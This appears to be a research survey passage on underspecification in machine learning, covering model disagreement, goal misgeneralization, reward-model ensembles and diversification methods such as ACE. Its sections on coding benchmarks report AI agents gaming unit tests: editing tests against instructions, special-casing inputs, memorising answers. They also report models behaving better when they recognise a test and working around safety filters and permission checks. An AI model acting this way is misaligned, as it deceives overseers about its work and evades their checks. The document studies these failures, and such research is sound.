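On ordinary test data, the rate of disagreement between training runs can be close to their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of new images, and their average error was 33.7%. Two networks with that error could have disagreed on anywhere from 0% to 67.4% of images.

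Jiang and colleagues explain the match between disagreement and error by *calibration*. A large set of networks is calibrated if, among images that a share q of the networks classify as waterbirds, a share q show waterbirds. On images that 90% of the networks classify as waterbirds, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the set is calibrated, 90% of these images show waterbirds, which 10% of the networks misclassify, and 10% show landbirds, which 90% misclassify. The average error is therefore also 18%.

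Calibration across a whole dataset can hide a failure in one group. If every network mislabels all waterbirds on land as landbirds, the networks never disagree about them, even though their error on that group is 100%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the calibration on new data also requires labels. Disagreement also did not match error for the ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained, which disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary test images but had an error of about 24%.

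Language models show a similar mixture. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained five copies of the same pre-trained language model, RoBERTa-large (2019), on each of 13 tasks, using a different random seed for each copy. The table gives averages for five of the tasks.

| Task | Average error | Disagreement between two copies | Standard deviation of accuracy |
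|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.5% | 3.2% | 0.2 points |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.1 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 15.0% | 5.2% | 0.2 points |
| COPA (choose the likelier cause or effect) | 26.8% | 32.4% | 12.8 points |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version (does one text imply another?) | 30.4% | 28.2% | 18.2 points |

The five copies were almost equally accurate on BoolQ. On average, two of them disagreed on 5.2% of the questions but gave the same wrong answer to 12.3%. Disagreement therefore revealed only about 30% of the questions that at least one of the two got wrong.

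The copies disagreed much more on COPA and RTE, but their accuracy also varied widely. Some had evidently learned the task much less well than others, so not all of them would count as fitting the data under a strict tolerance. Much of the disagreement may come from failed training runs.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that separately trained models gave for the next token, a word or piece of a word. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones did not. The models agreed less about infrequent tokens and content words than about frequent tokens and function words such as "the". This fits the idea that training constrains predictions less where examples are scarce. But it is only indirect evidence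 about typical-looking inputs, because it concerns rare words rather than rare combinations of common words.

### Disputed by trained models or disputed in principle

Researchers have also measured how many disputed inputs a comparison of trained models misses. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures for a set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

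- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of answers that would change if one of these models replaced the best one.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one of these models differs from the best one.

Ambiguity is the share of examples in a dataset on which hypotheses that fit the data disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that it is therefore also the abstention rate of a system that declines to predict whenever they disagree.

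The share of points on which two rules disagree can be much smaller than the share on which at least some of the rules disagree, as with the intervals in the previous section. In a small example from Marx and colleagues, any two of four equally accurate linear rules disagree on 50 of 100 points, but each of the 100 points has at least two rules that disagree on it.

They then studied eight datasets about people in the US criminal justice system. In one, drawn from the COMPAS records, the task was to predict whether a person would be arrested again. For each person in the training set, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the best model's prediction for that person. If this classifier's error was within one percentage point of the best model's, they counted the case as disputed.

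By this test, 44% of the cases were disputed, and discrepancy was 17%. The researchers also trained 1,100 linear classifiers in the usual way, varying only the penalties on large weights. Those models disagreed on just 10% of the cases, so ordinary training missed more than three-quarters of the disputed cases. Across the eight datasets, the exact method found that 4% to 53% of cases were disputed.

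Trained models come much closer to showing the full extent of disagreement if their training data vary too. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested this with small decision trees on another version of the COMPAS data. They trained 500 trees with different settings and random resamples of the data, and these trees disagreed on 48% of the cases. An exhaustive search found more than two million trees within the tolerance, which disagreed on 52%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Marx and colleagues, because the tolerance was looser and the trees used only yes-or-no features.

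Frohnapfel and colleagues also created artificial data in which half the points belonged to two completely overlapping classes. Good models should split evenly on those points. 10,000 trees trained on identical data made similar predictions there, even with different settings, while 200 trees trained on resamples showed most of the expected disagreement. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' caution about varying only the random seed.

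High ambiguity can arise without a rival rule like "judge by the background". No amount of further data would determine the labels of the overlapping points. The best linear classifier for the COMPAS data was wrong about a third of the time, so many of those disagreements may also come from outcomes that the recorded features can't predict.

An input can also count as disputed under ambiguity because one model among two million disagrees with the rest. Frohnapfel and colleagues' *conflict ratio* instead measures the share of models that give the less common answer, from 0 for unanimity to 0.5 for an even split. A system that abstained only above a chosen ratio would answer more often, but it would lose the guarantee that comes with unanimity.

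*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy. Ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, beyond which including less accurate models added few inputs on which the models disagreed. These models came from actual training runs, so the levelling off may partly reflect how similar such runs are.

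Disputed cases are more common for some groups of people than for others. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied most near decision boundaries and disproportionately for members of minority groups. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found disputes in 72.9% of cases for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. Here "minority" refers to a social group, not to inputs on which core and spurious features conflict.

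Nobody can search exhaustively over large neural networks, so disagreement between plausible trained networks gives only a lower limit on the share of disputed inputs. That share also depends on the test of plausibility. It is close to 100% with no test, and 5.0% on Waterbirds when only the bird rule and the background rule are compared.

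## Tasks on which an agent's intended goal and a proxy part ways

Training can leave it unclear which goal an agent has learned, just as it can leave unclear which rule a classifier has learned. Suppose a mouse in a computer-generated maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, and nearly every training maze has the cheese in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn the same reward in almost all of the mazes. They differ only when the cheese is somewhere else, and those mazes contain walls, a mouse and cheese like all the others.

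The example comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The *true goal* is the one the designers intend, and a *proxy goal* is another that rewards similar behaviour in most of training. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing the proxy. A mouse that takes the shortest route to an empty corner of a new maze has kept its skill but has the wrong goal, whereas one that bumps into walls has lost its skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that improving only an agent's skill could make such failures worse.

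### Levels that separate two goals

Each maze is a *level*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its *return* in a level is the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for less. On a scale of returns from 0 to 1, a level is

- *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal;
- *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

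A distinguishing level is a separating case for goals instead of labels. Moving the cheese doesn't always produce one. If the cheese lies on the only short route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner picks it up as fast as any mouse could, so training on that level doesn't favor the true goal over the proxy.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so let ε be the largest shortfall in average return that still counts as near-optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy is near-optimal in training but, in later use, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best return for the true goal.

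The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level. In each distinguishing level, choose one that falls more than C short on the true goal.
2. In non-distinguishing levels this policy loses nothing, by definition.
3. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.
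4. In later use it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, or more than βC on average.

For example, if 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 per maze on average in training. If 90% of later mazes have the cheese away from the corner and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average loss is more than 0.72.

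The argument works like the one about tolerance in Waterbirds, where judging by the background gets 5.0% of the training labels wrong. It shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but not that training will produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the tendencies that make training prefer one policy to another, so experiments are needed to determine how often the failure happens.

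### How many separating levels ordinary training needs

They built three kinds of maze, each with one generator for distinguishing levels and another for non-distinguishing ones. A few mazes end up in the wrong class.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Typical distinguishing level | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
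| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests | About 10% |

The ordinary method was *domain randomization*, which draws a new batch of levels from a fixed distribution for each training round and adjusts the policy to raise its average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels.

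Below the shares in the last column, the policies scored poorly on the true goal in distinguishing levels. They still did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned high proxy returns on distinguishing ones, so they had learned to navigate. At an α of 1%, mice still learned to run to the corner even though the generator kept supplying mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the failure wasn't due to a complete lack of examples.

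In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the coin normally lies at the end of the level. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, having 2% distinguishing levels in training was enough to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller positive share, so CoinRun's threshold could be anywhere below 2%. Mazes that look much alike had thresholds of about 1% and 10%, so a safe share in one task is a poor guide to a safe share in another. Much longer training helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

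### Training where the regret is highest

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study changes which levels the agent trains on. It uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets:

regret(π, θ) = best return in level θ − return of policy π in level θ

A mouse that ignores the cheese has zero regret in mazes with the cheese in the corner and high regret in other mazes. *Minimax expected regret* training is meant to find the policy with the lowest expected regret on its own worst-case distribution of levels. In practice, a second program called the *adversary* chooses levels to make the agent's regret high, and the agent trains on those levels.

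Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum falls at most ε short of the best return on any distribution of the available levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε, whichever levels it meets later. This bound doesn't depend on the share α. If the agent can't see everything about its level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret the agent can't avoid.

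Picking the levels with the highest regret works better than picking those with the lowest return. If some mazes wall off the cheese, every policy scores zero in them, and an adversary rewarded for low returns could fill the training with these unsolvable mazes. Regret in them is zero, so an adversary rewarded for high regret gains nothing by choosing them.

Two existing methods approximate this adversary. *Prioritized level replay* estimates the regret of newly generated levels, stores those with the highest estimates, and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones.

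Storage can make rare levels common in training. Suppose, as an idealised case, that one maze in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, the mouse always runs to the corner, and the store holds 100 mazes. After generating 100,000 mazes, the program has found about 100 with high regret, enough to fill the store. The mouse then trains almost entirely on a kind of maze that makes up 0.1% of the original distribution. Once it learns to go to the cheese, the regret of those mazes falls and others can replace them.

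In the experiments, the adversaries picked distinguishing levels more often than chance in most settings. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method tested succeeded at an α of 1%, while domain randomization needed an α of about 10%. ACCEL did best when a separate algorithm solved each maze to supply the exact best return. With that information, it avoided the failure in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

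The methods don't work if they have no distinguishing levels to store. When α is zero, the generator never produces one, and the standard edits never turned a level of one class into the other. ACCEL prevented the failure even at zero when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. The designers didn't need to know which levels would expose the proxy, but the level generator or the edits had to be able to produce them.

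The other weakness is poor estimates of regret. Outside simple mazes, the best possible return is usually unknown, so the practical version substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose an agent in Keys and Chests wastes its time on keys and never opens more than one of three chests. Its best return so far equals its current return, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary drops a level it should have kept. In that environment, ACCEL with these estimates did worse than domain randomization.

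The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may be badly specified in these edge cases. If the program rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, training on more of those mazes would strengthen the wrong goal.

### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

Language models that write software may receive a reward that is wrong in the cases where the intended goal and the proxy differ. Developers often judge such an agent's code by *unit tests*, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with expected values. On an ordinary task, code that does what the description asks also passes the tests. If a test contains a mistake, the agent has to choose between following the description and passing the test.

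Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks on purpose. They started from 103 hard programming-contest problems in a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and 349 repair jobs on real software projects from SWE-bench. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

- A *one-off* change replaces a single expected value. In one problem, a function should count the whole numbers from 10 to 20 that meet certain conditions. The correct count is 2, and the altered test demands 3.
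- A *conflicting* change adds a test that contradicts an existing one, for example by demanding a second answer for the same input.

The instructions told the agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passes every test on such a task must have departed from the description or broken the rules, so the pass rate directly measures what Zhong and colleagues call cheating. They checked the altered SWE-bench tests against known solutions and discarded those that a correct solution still passed. They had no standard solutions for the contest problems, so a few of those may be passable without cheating.

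OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, counted how many times a test had called it, or returned an object programmed to equal any text. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

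GPT-5's rate on the conflicting contest problems depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, ranging from 92% with looser wording to 1% with the strictest. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which no honest solution could do. A high rate under those instructions is weak evidence that the model had learned a goal of passing tests, because it had been told to pass them. The strict instructions for SWE-bench did not include that requirement, so the 54% rate there is stronger evidence of such a goal.

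Two studies from November 2026 tested current models on the contest problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models access to files and a command line. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) mainly tested OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid explicitly forbade code that treats test inputs as special cases. An agent could instead write "ABORT" and explain the problem.

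| Model | Situation | Agents that cheated | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One test altered | 39 of 90 (43%) | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One test altered | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | One test altered | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | Ghosh |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Faulty test, working alone | 7% | Vaid |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Faulty test, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) | Vaid |
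| Claude Opus 5.5 | Faulty test, shown a teammate's accepted cheat | 0 of 84 | Vaid |

None of Ghosh's models passed a task with conflicting tests. Sonnet cheated far more often than both the smaller Haiku and the stronger Opus, so the rates don't simply rise or fall with capability. Vaid found that adding one factual sentence about how the checker works raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate about sixfold, although the instructions still included the rule against cheating. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases, even when it could see a successful cheat.

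When a network mistakes the mallard in the bamboo forest for a landbird, its output gives no sign that it registered a conflict. In 55 cases, Ghosh's agents read the test file, found the faulty test and wrote an exception for it, 16 times before running any test. Asked afterwards for a report, they named the exception every time. The difficulty was therefore less in detecting the separating case than in what the agents did about it. Letting agents flag a task for a person can help. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a SWE-bench task this way, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

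A planted contradiction is also a rather special separating case, because anyone who compares the test with the description can see it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses no contradictions. It sets 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a data format to an entire operating system kernel. The tests that an agent can see check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and a hidden test would need all three in one query. The description requires these combinations, which are new but made of familiar features, like a waterbird on land.

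Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the pass rates on the two sets of tests. All their agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests, much as the patched rule memorises 240 bird pictures.

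Zhao and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking, but this is too broad, because a programmer who honestly tries to build a database may also get each feature right and make mistakes where the features interact. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if many failures came from a lack of skill. The memorised compiler clearly served the proxy, but we can't tell from a failed query alone whether the agent had the wrong goal or made a mistake.

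### What built tasks can show about frequency

The share of ordinary tasks on which this failure occurs is a product of two numbers:

share of tasks with the failure = α × (rate of failure on separating tasks)

ImpossibleBench sets α, the share of tasks with a faulty test, to 100% and measures the failure rate on those tasks. It can't estimate α for real programming tasks, because the researchers added the contradictions themselves. A failure rate of 43% would affect about 4 in 10,000 real tasks if one in 1,000 had a faulty test like these, and 430 in 10,000 if one in ten did.

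Contradictions between a task's description and its tests can occur without anyone planting them. Ghosh found that an original LiveCodeBench problem, included as a control, already had a visible test that disagreed with its description. In three runs, agents adapted their code to pass that test. One defect isn't enough to estimate a rate, and contest problems aren't a random sample of programming work. A better estimate would require carefully comparing descriptions with tests in a random sample of real tasks. Vaid also leaves open how often a first cheat arises among agents in real use.

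The second number may not carry over to real use either. It depends heavily on circumstances, as the effect of one sentence on gpt-5.6-luna shows, and on the kind of task. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cheating rate of roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a different set of built tasks, compared with Ghosh's 5.6% and Vaid's zero.

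Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. On one of peralice's tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). These were quick experiments, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a task from an established benchmark, so a low rate of cheating on purpose-built tasks doesn't necessarily mean the behaviour has gone.

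Anthropic's audits suggest that such recognition is common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size or direction. If models behave better in tests, tasks built for testing underestimate the failure rate. Such tasks could also overestimate it, for instance if a model treats an obviously artificial task as a puzzle in which only passing matters.

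Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems but measures something different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with such checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These acts differ from gaming a unit test. The percentage also covers all monitored completions, many of which presumably offered no occasion for a workaround. If only one completion in 10,000 offered such an occasion, the model could have failed on almost any share of those occasions and the total would still be below 0.01%.

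### Ensembles of reward models

For work that unit tests can't check, such as essays or advice, developers commonly use a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses, and then train a language model to earn high scores. The score is a proxy for quality. Several reward models may fit the same comparisons but score a new response differently, which suggests using an *ensemble* of them and distrusting responses on which they disagree.

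Whether this works depends on how the ensemble's members err. For example, five reward models might each score two responses. One model overrates the first response by five points, while the other four score it correctly. All five overrate the second by one point.

| | One model wrong by 5 points | All five wrong by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the average score | 1 point | 1 point |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 2 points | 0 |
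| Error of the lowest score | 0 | 1 point |

Both responses gain equally if training uses the average. Disagreement exposes only the first, and taking the lowest score also corrects only the first.

Early experiments found both kinds of error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews this work. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles often reduced exploitation of errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training than when they diverged only during it. Even then, all the members shared some errors, which the language model could still exploit. Gleave and Irving (2022) reported that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose new comparisons for people to label worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its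 actual error.

Afrin and Shihab give the mathematics behind this pattern. Suppose J reward models, or *judges*, each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Leaving aside constant differences between judges on a given question, they show that

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

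where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their own average. The two quantities add up to σ². Whatever part of the error doesn't show up as disagreement remains in the average. The table gives the values for five judges with σ² = 1. The last column is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance left in the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
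|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The ensemble with the least disagreement has the least reliable average. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.5, averaging even 100 of them is only about as reliable as averaging two independent ones.

Nobody can measure the judges' shared error from their scores alone. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, long answers may really be one point better, or every judge may overrate them by a point. The scores, and therefore the disagreement between judges, are the same in both cases. The ensemble has the same problem as ten networks that all rely on the background.

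Training makes shared errors more harmful because it searches for high scores. Imagine that a language model writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. For errors without unusually long tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the score of the chosen response overstates its quality by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, where v is roughly the error variance left in the average and the judges have no constant bias. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6, so the limit is 1.8 points for 16 responses and 2.9 points for 1,000. With independent judges it is 1.7 points for 1,000. These are upper limits, and the actual overstatement may be smaller. But the search will tend to find responses whose errors survive averaging, and on those the judges may well agree.

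An ensemble therefore disagrees where a response exploits a fault that only some members have. Detecting a fault they all share requires a separate measure of quality. A stronger judge is a common substitute, but Afrin and Shihab show that the judge's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If these errors have a variance of 0.5, the apparent error variance of the average rises from 0.60 to 1.10 in the middle row, while the disagreement stays at 0.40.

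Two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining measures that work differently, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge outside the ensemble. For code, the exact check will often be a set of unit tests, so somebody still has to make sure the tests match the description.

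## Training models to disagree in order to find the disputed inputs

The reward models in an ensemble can share errors because they were trained on the same comparisons in much the same way. Image networks can also share errors, because gradient descent tends to learn whichever features are easiest, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Starting from a different random point rarely changes which features those are.

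Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, found that adding a second, independently trained network helps little. They removed the minority images from the training set to create Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation"), then trained two networks on it independently. The pair classified 34.8% of the worst group correctly. Using a few labelled images to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network classified the birds well. Their own method, which trains two models to disagree, reached 82.4%.

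Requesting labels for the pictures a network is least certain about does not help much either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that this uncertainty depends on whatever spurious feature the network has learned, so the requests will not include the mallard in the bamboo forest.

### Agreeing on the labelled pictures and disagreeing elsewhere

One remedy is to reward disagreement during training. Every model has to match the labels on the labelled pictures, so the disagreement has to come from a second set of pictures, the *unlabelled pool*. Training then minimises

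(errors on the labelled pictures) + α × (penalty for agreeing on the pool)

where α sets the weight of the penalty. If the pool contains waterbirds on land, two background models pay a large penalty there, while a background model and a bird model pay a small one. Nobody has to label those pictures or know which ones they are.

The methods differ in how they measure agreement. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which asks for as much disagreement as possible. It trains the first model normally, then trains the second to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on the pool. If the two models give a picture probabilities p₁ and p₂ of showing a waterbird, the penalty is

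−ln [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. Two models that both give 90% have a penalty of 1.71. If the second changes to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case where colour and shape always match in training, the first model uses only colour, and the pool contains only the combinations missing from training. The second model then learns to use only shape.

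Lee and colleagues object that disagreement doesn't guarantee a new feature. A model that reverses every answer of a background model disagrees with it completely but still looks only at the background. Their method, DivDis, therefore makes the models' answers statistically independent. It uses one network with two or more output layers, called *heads*, which share the same features and train together. For each pair of heads, the penalty is the *mutual information* between their answers:

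sum over answers a and b of p(a, b) × ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of the pool on which the first head answers a and the second answers b. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of all four kinds of Waterbirds picture. A bird head and a background head give each pair of answers on 25% of the pool, which is 50% × 50%, so the penalty is zero. Two identical background heads have a penalty of 0.69, and so do a background head and its reverse. An optional second term keeps each head's share of "waterbird" answers close to a preset figure, because a head that gave one answer to the whole pool would also count as independent of the other.

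The third method, ACE, asks for disagreement on only part of the pool. It comes from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, work partly funded by the company Aligned AI. With two heads, A and B, each update has four steps:

1. For every picture in a batch from the pool, calculate the probability that A answers "waterbird" and B "landbird", and the probability of the reverse.
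2. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, select the k pictures with the highest probability.
3. Treat the disagreement as correct on the selected pictures, and give each head its own temporary label.
4. Adjust both heads to fit the temporary labels and the real labels on the labelled pictures.

The user sets a lower bound on the share of the pool that the heads should disagree about, and the number k comes from this bound. By default, ACE splits this share equally between the two kinds of disagreement. Training starts with a bound of zero and raises it gradually.

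### One ACE update on six pictures

Suppose each head adds up two pieces of evidence for a waterbird:

log-odds of "waterbird" = u × (bird score) + v ×

The bird score is 1 for a clear waterbird and −1 for a clear landbird, and the background score is 1 for water and −1 for land. Head A starts with u = 1 and v = 1.5, and head B with u = 0.5 and v = 2, so both rely mainly on the background. In two of the six pictures in the pool, a branch or a wave half hides the bird, and the bird score is 0.6 or −0.6. The user set the lower bound at one third, so ACE selects one picture for each kind of disagreement.

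| Picture | Chance of "waterbird": A, B | A "waterbird", B "landbird" | A "landbird", B "waterbird" | After the update: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on the ocean | 92%, 92% | 7% | 7% | 93%, 93% |
| Sparrow in a forest | 8%, 8% | 7% | 7% | 7%, 7% |
| Mallard in bamboo | 38%, 18% | **31%** | 11% | 68%, 13% |
| Half-hidden pelican in a forest | 29%, 15% | 24% | 11% | 52%, 12% |
| Woodpecker over a lake | 62%, 82% | 11% | **31%** | 32%, 87% |
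| Half-hidden warbler over the ocean | 71%, 85% | 11% | 24% | 48%, 88% |

At the start, both heads classify the mallard as a landbird and the woodpecker as a waterbird. ACE selects these two pictures because the heads differ most on them. For A, it temporarily labels the mallard a waterbird and the woodpecker a landbird, and for B it swaps the labels. The last column shows the result of one gradient step of size 0.5, including the effect of labelled pictures like the gull and the sparrow. A's weight on the bird rises from 1 to 1.66 and its weight on the background falls from 1.5 to 0.92. B's weight on the bird falls to 0.36 and its weight on the background rises to 2.22.

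A now also classifies the pelican as a waterbird and the warbler as a landbird, although ACE selected neither picture. The heads have begun to learn different rules, one based on the bird and one based on the background. The update does not indicate which rule is right, and A learned the bird rule only because it started with slightly more weight on the bird.

ACE doesn't push for disagreement on the gull or the sparrow, where the two rules agree. With the same starting probabilities, D-BAT's penalty would be 1.97 for the gull and 0.86 for the mallard, so it would push hardest for disagreement on the gull, which isn't disputed.

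### The mix rate

Daniels and colleagues call the share of the pool on which the competing concepts disagree the *mix rate*. For two concepts C₁ and C₂ it is

r = probability that C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x), for a random x from the pool

If the pool had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, the mix rate of bird and background would be 5.0%. Each method makes an assumption about this rate, which we can identify by working out when the correct pair of rules would have no penalty.

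| Method | What it penalises | Mix rate at which the correct pair has no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Agreement on any picture | 1 |
| DivDis | Statistical dependence between the heads | About 0.5 |
| ACE | Lack of confident disagreement on the selected pictures | Any rate at or above the chosen bound |

The figure for DivDis is 0.5 when each concept splits the pool evenly. In general, if shares a and b of the pool count as "waterbird" under the two concepts, it is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. A pool with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set has a = 23.2% and b = 25.9%, which gives 37%. DivDis would therefore penalise the correct pair for disagreeing on too few pictures. ACE's condition applies to each kind of disagreement separately, so one kind can be too rare even when the total is high enough. For pools where the two kinds are unbalanced, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that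 selects the most disputed pictures of either kind.

Training may not find the correct pair even if that pair incurs no penalty. As Daniels and colleagues note, ordinary training doesn't penalise the correct pair either, nor does it penalise two copies of the background rule. A low bound is safe but leaves many wrong pairs unpenalised, while a high one risks forcing the heads to disagree about gulls on the ocean.

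The user therefore has to estimate how common disputed inputs are before the method has found them. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of bounds and measuring its loss on held-out data. The loss should stay roughly level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise as ACE starts requiring false disagreements. The signal was very strong on their artificial datasets and moderate on real photographs. However, they knew the right answers when they chose the cut-off for an acceptable loss, and the search takes many training runs.

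ACE also has trouble with very rare cases, because it selects examples within each batch. The image and text experiments used batches of 64 unlabelled examples. At a mix rate of 1%, about 53% of such batches would contain no separating case, so any example ACE selected from them would be a mistake. Larger batches would help. Adding likely separating cases to the pool would also help, if someone already knew where to find them.

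### What the experiments found

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets in which two concepts matched perfectly in training. One was a set of points on a plane, two were made of small pictures joined in pairs, and three were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without the exceptions. They set the pool's mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and measured how accurately the two heads reproduced both concepts.

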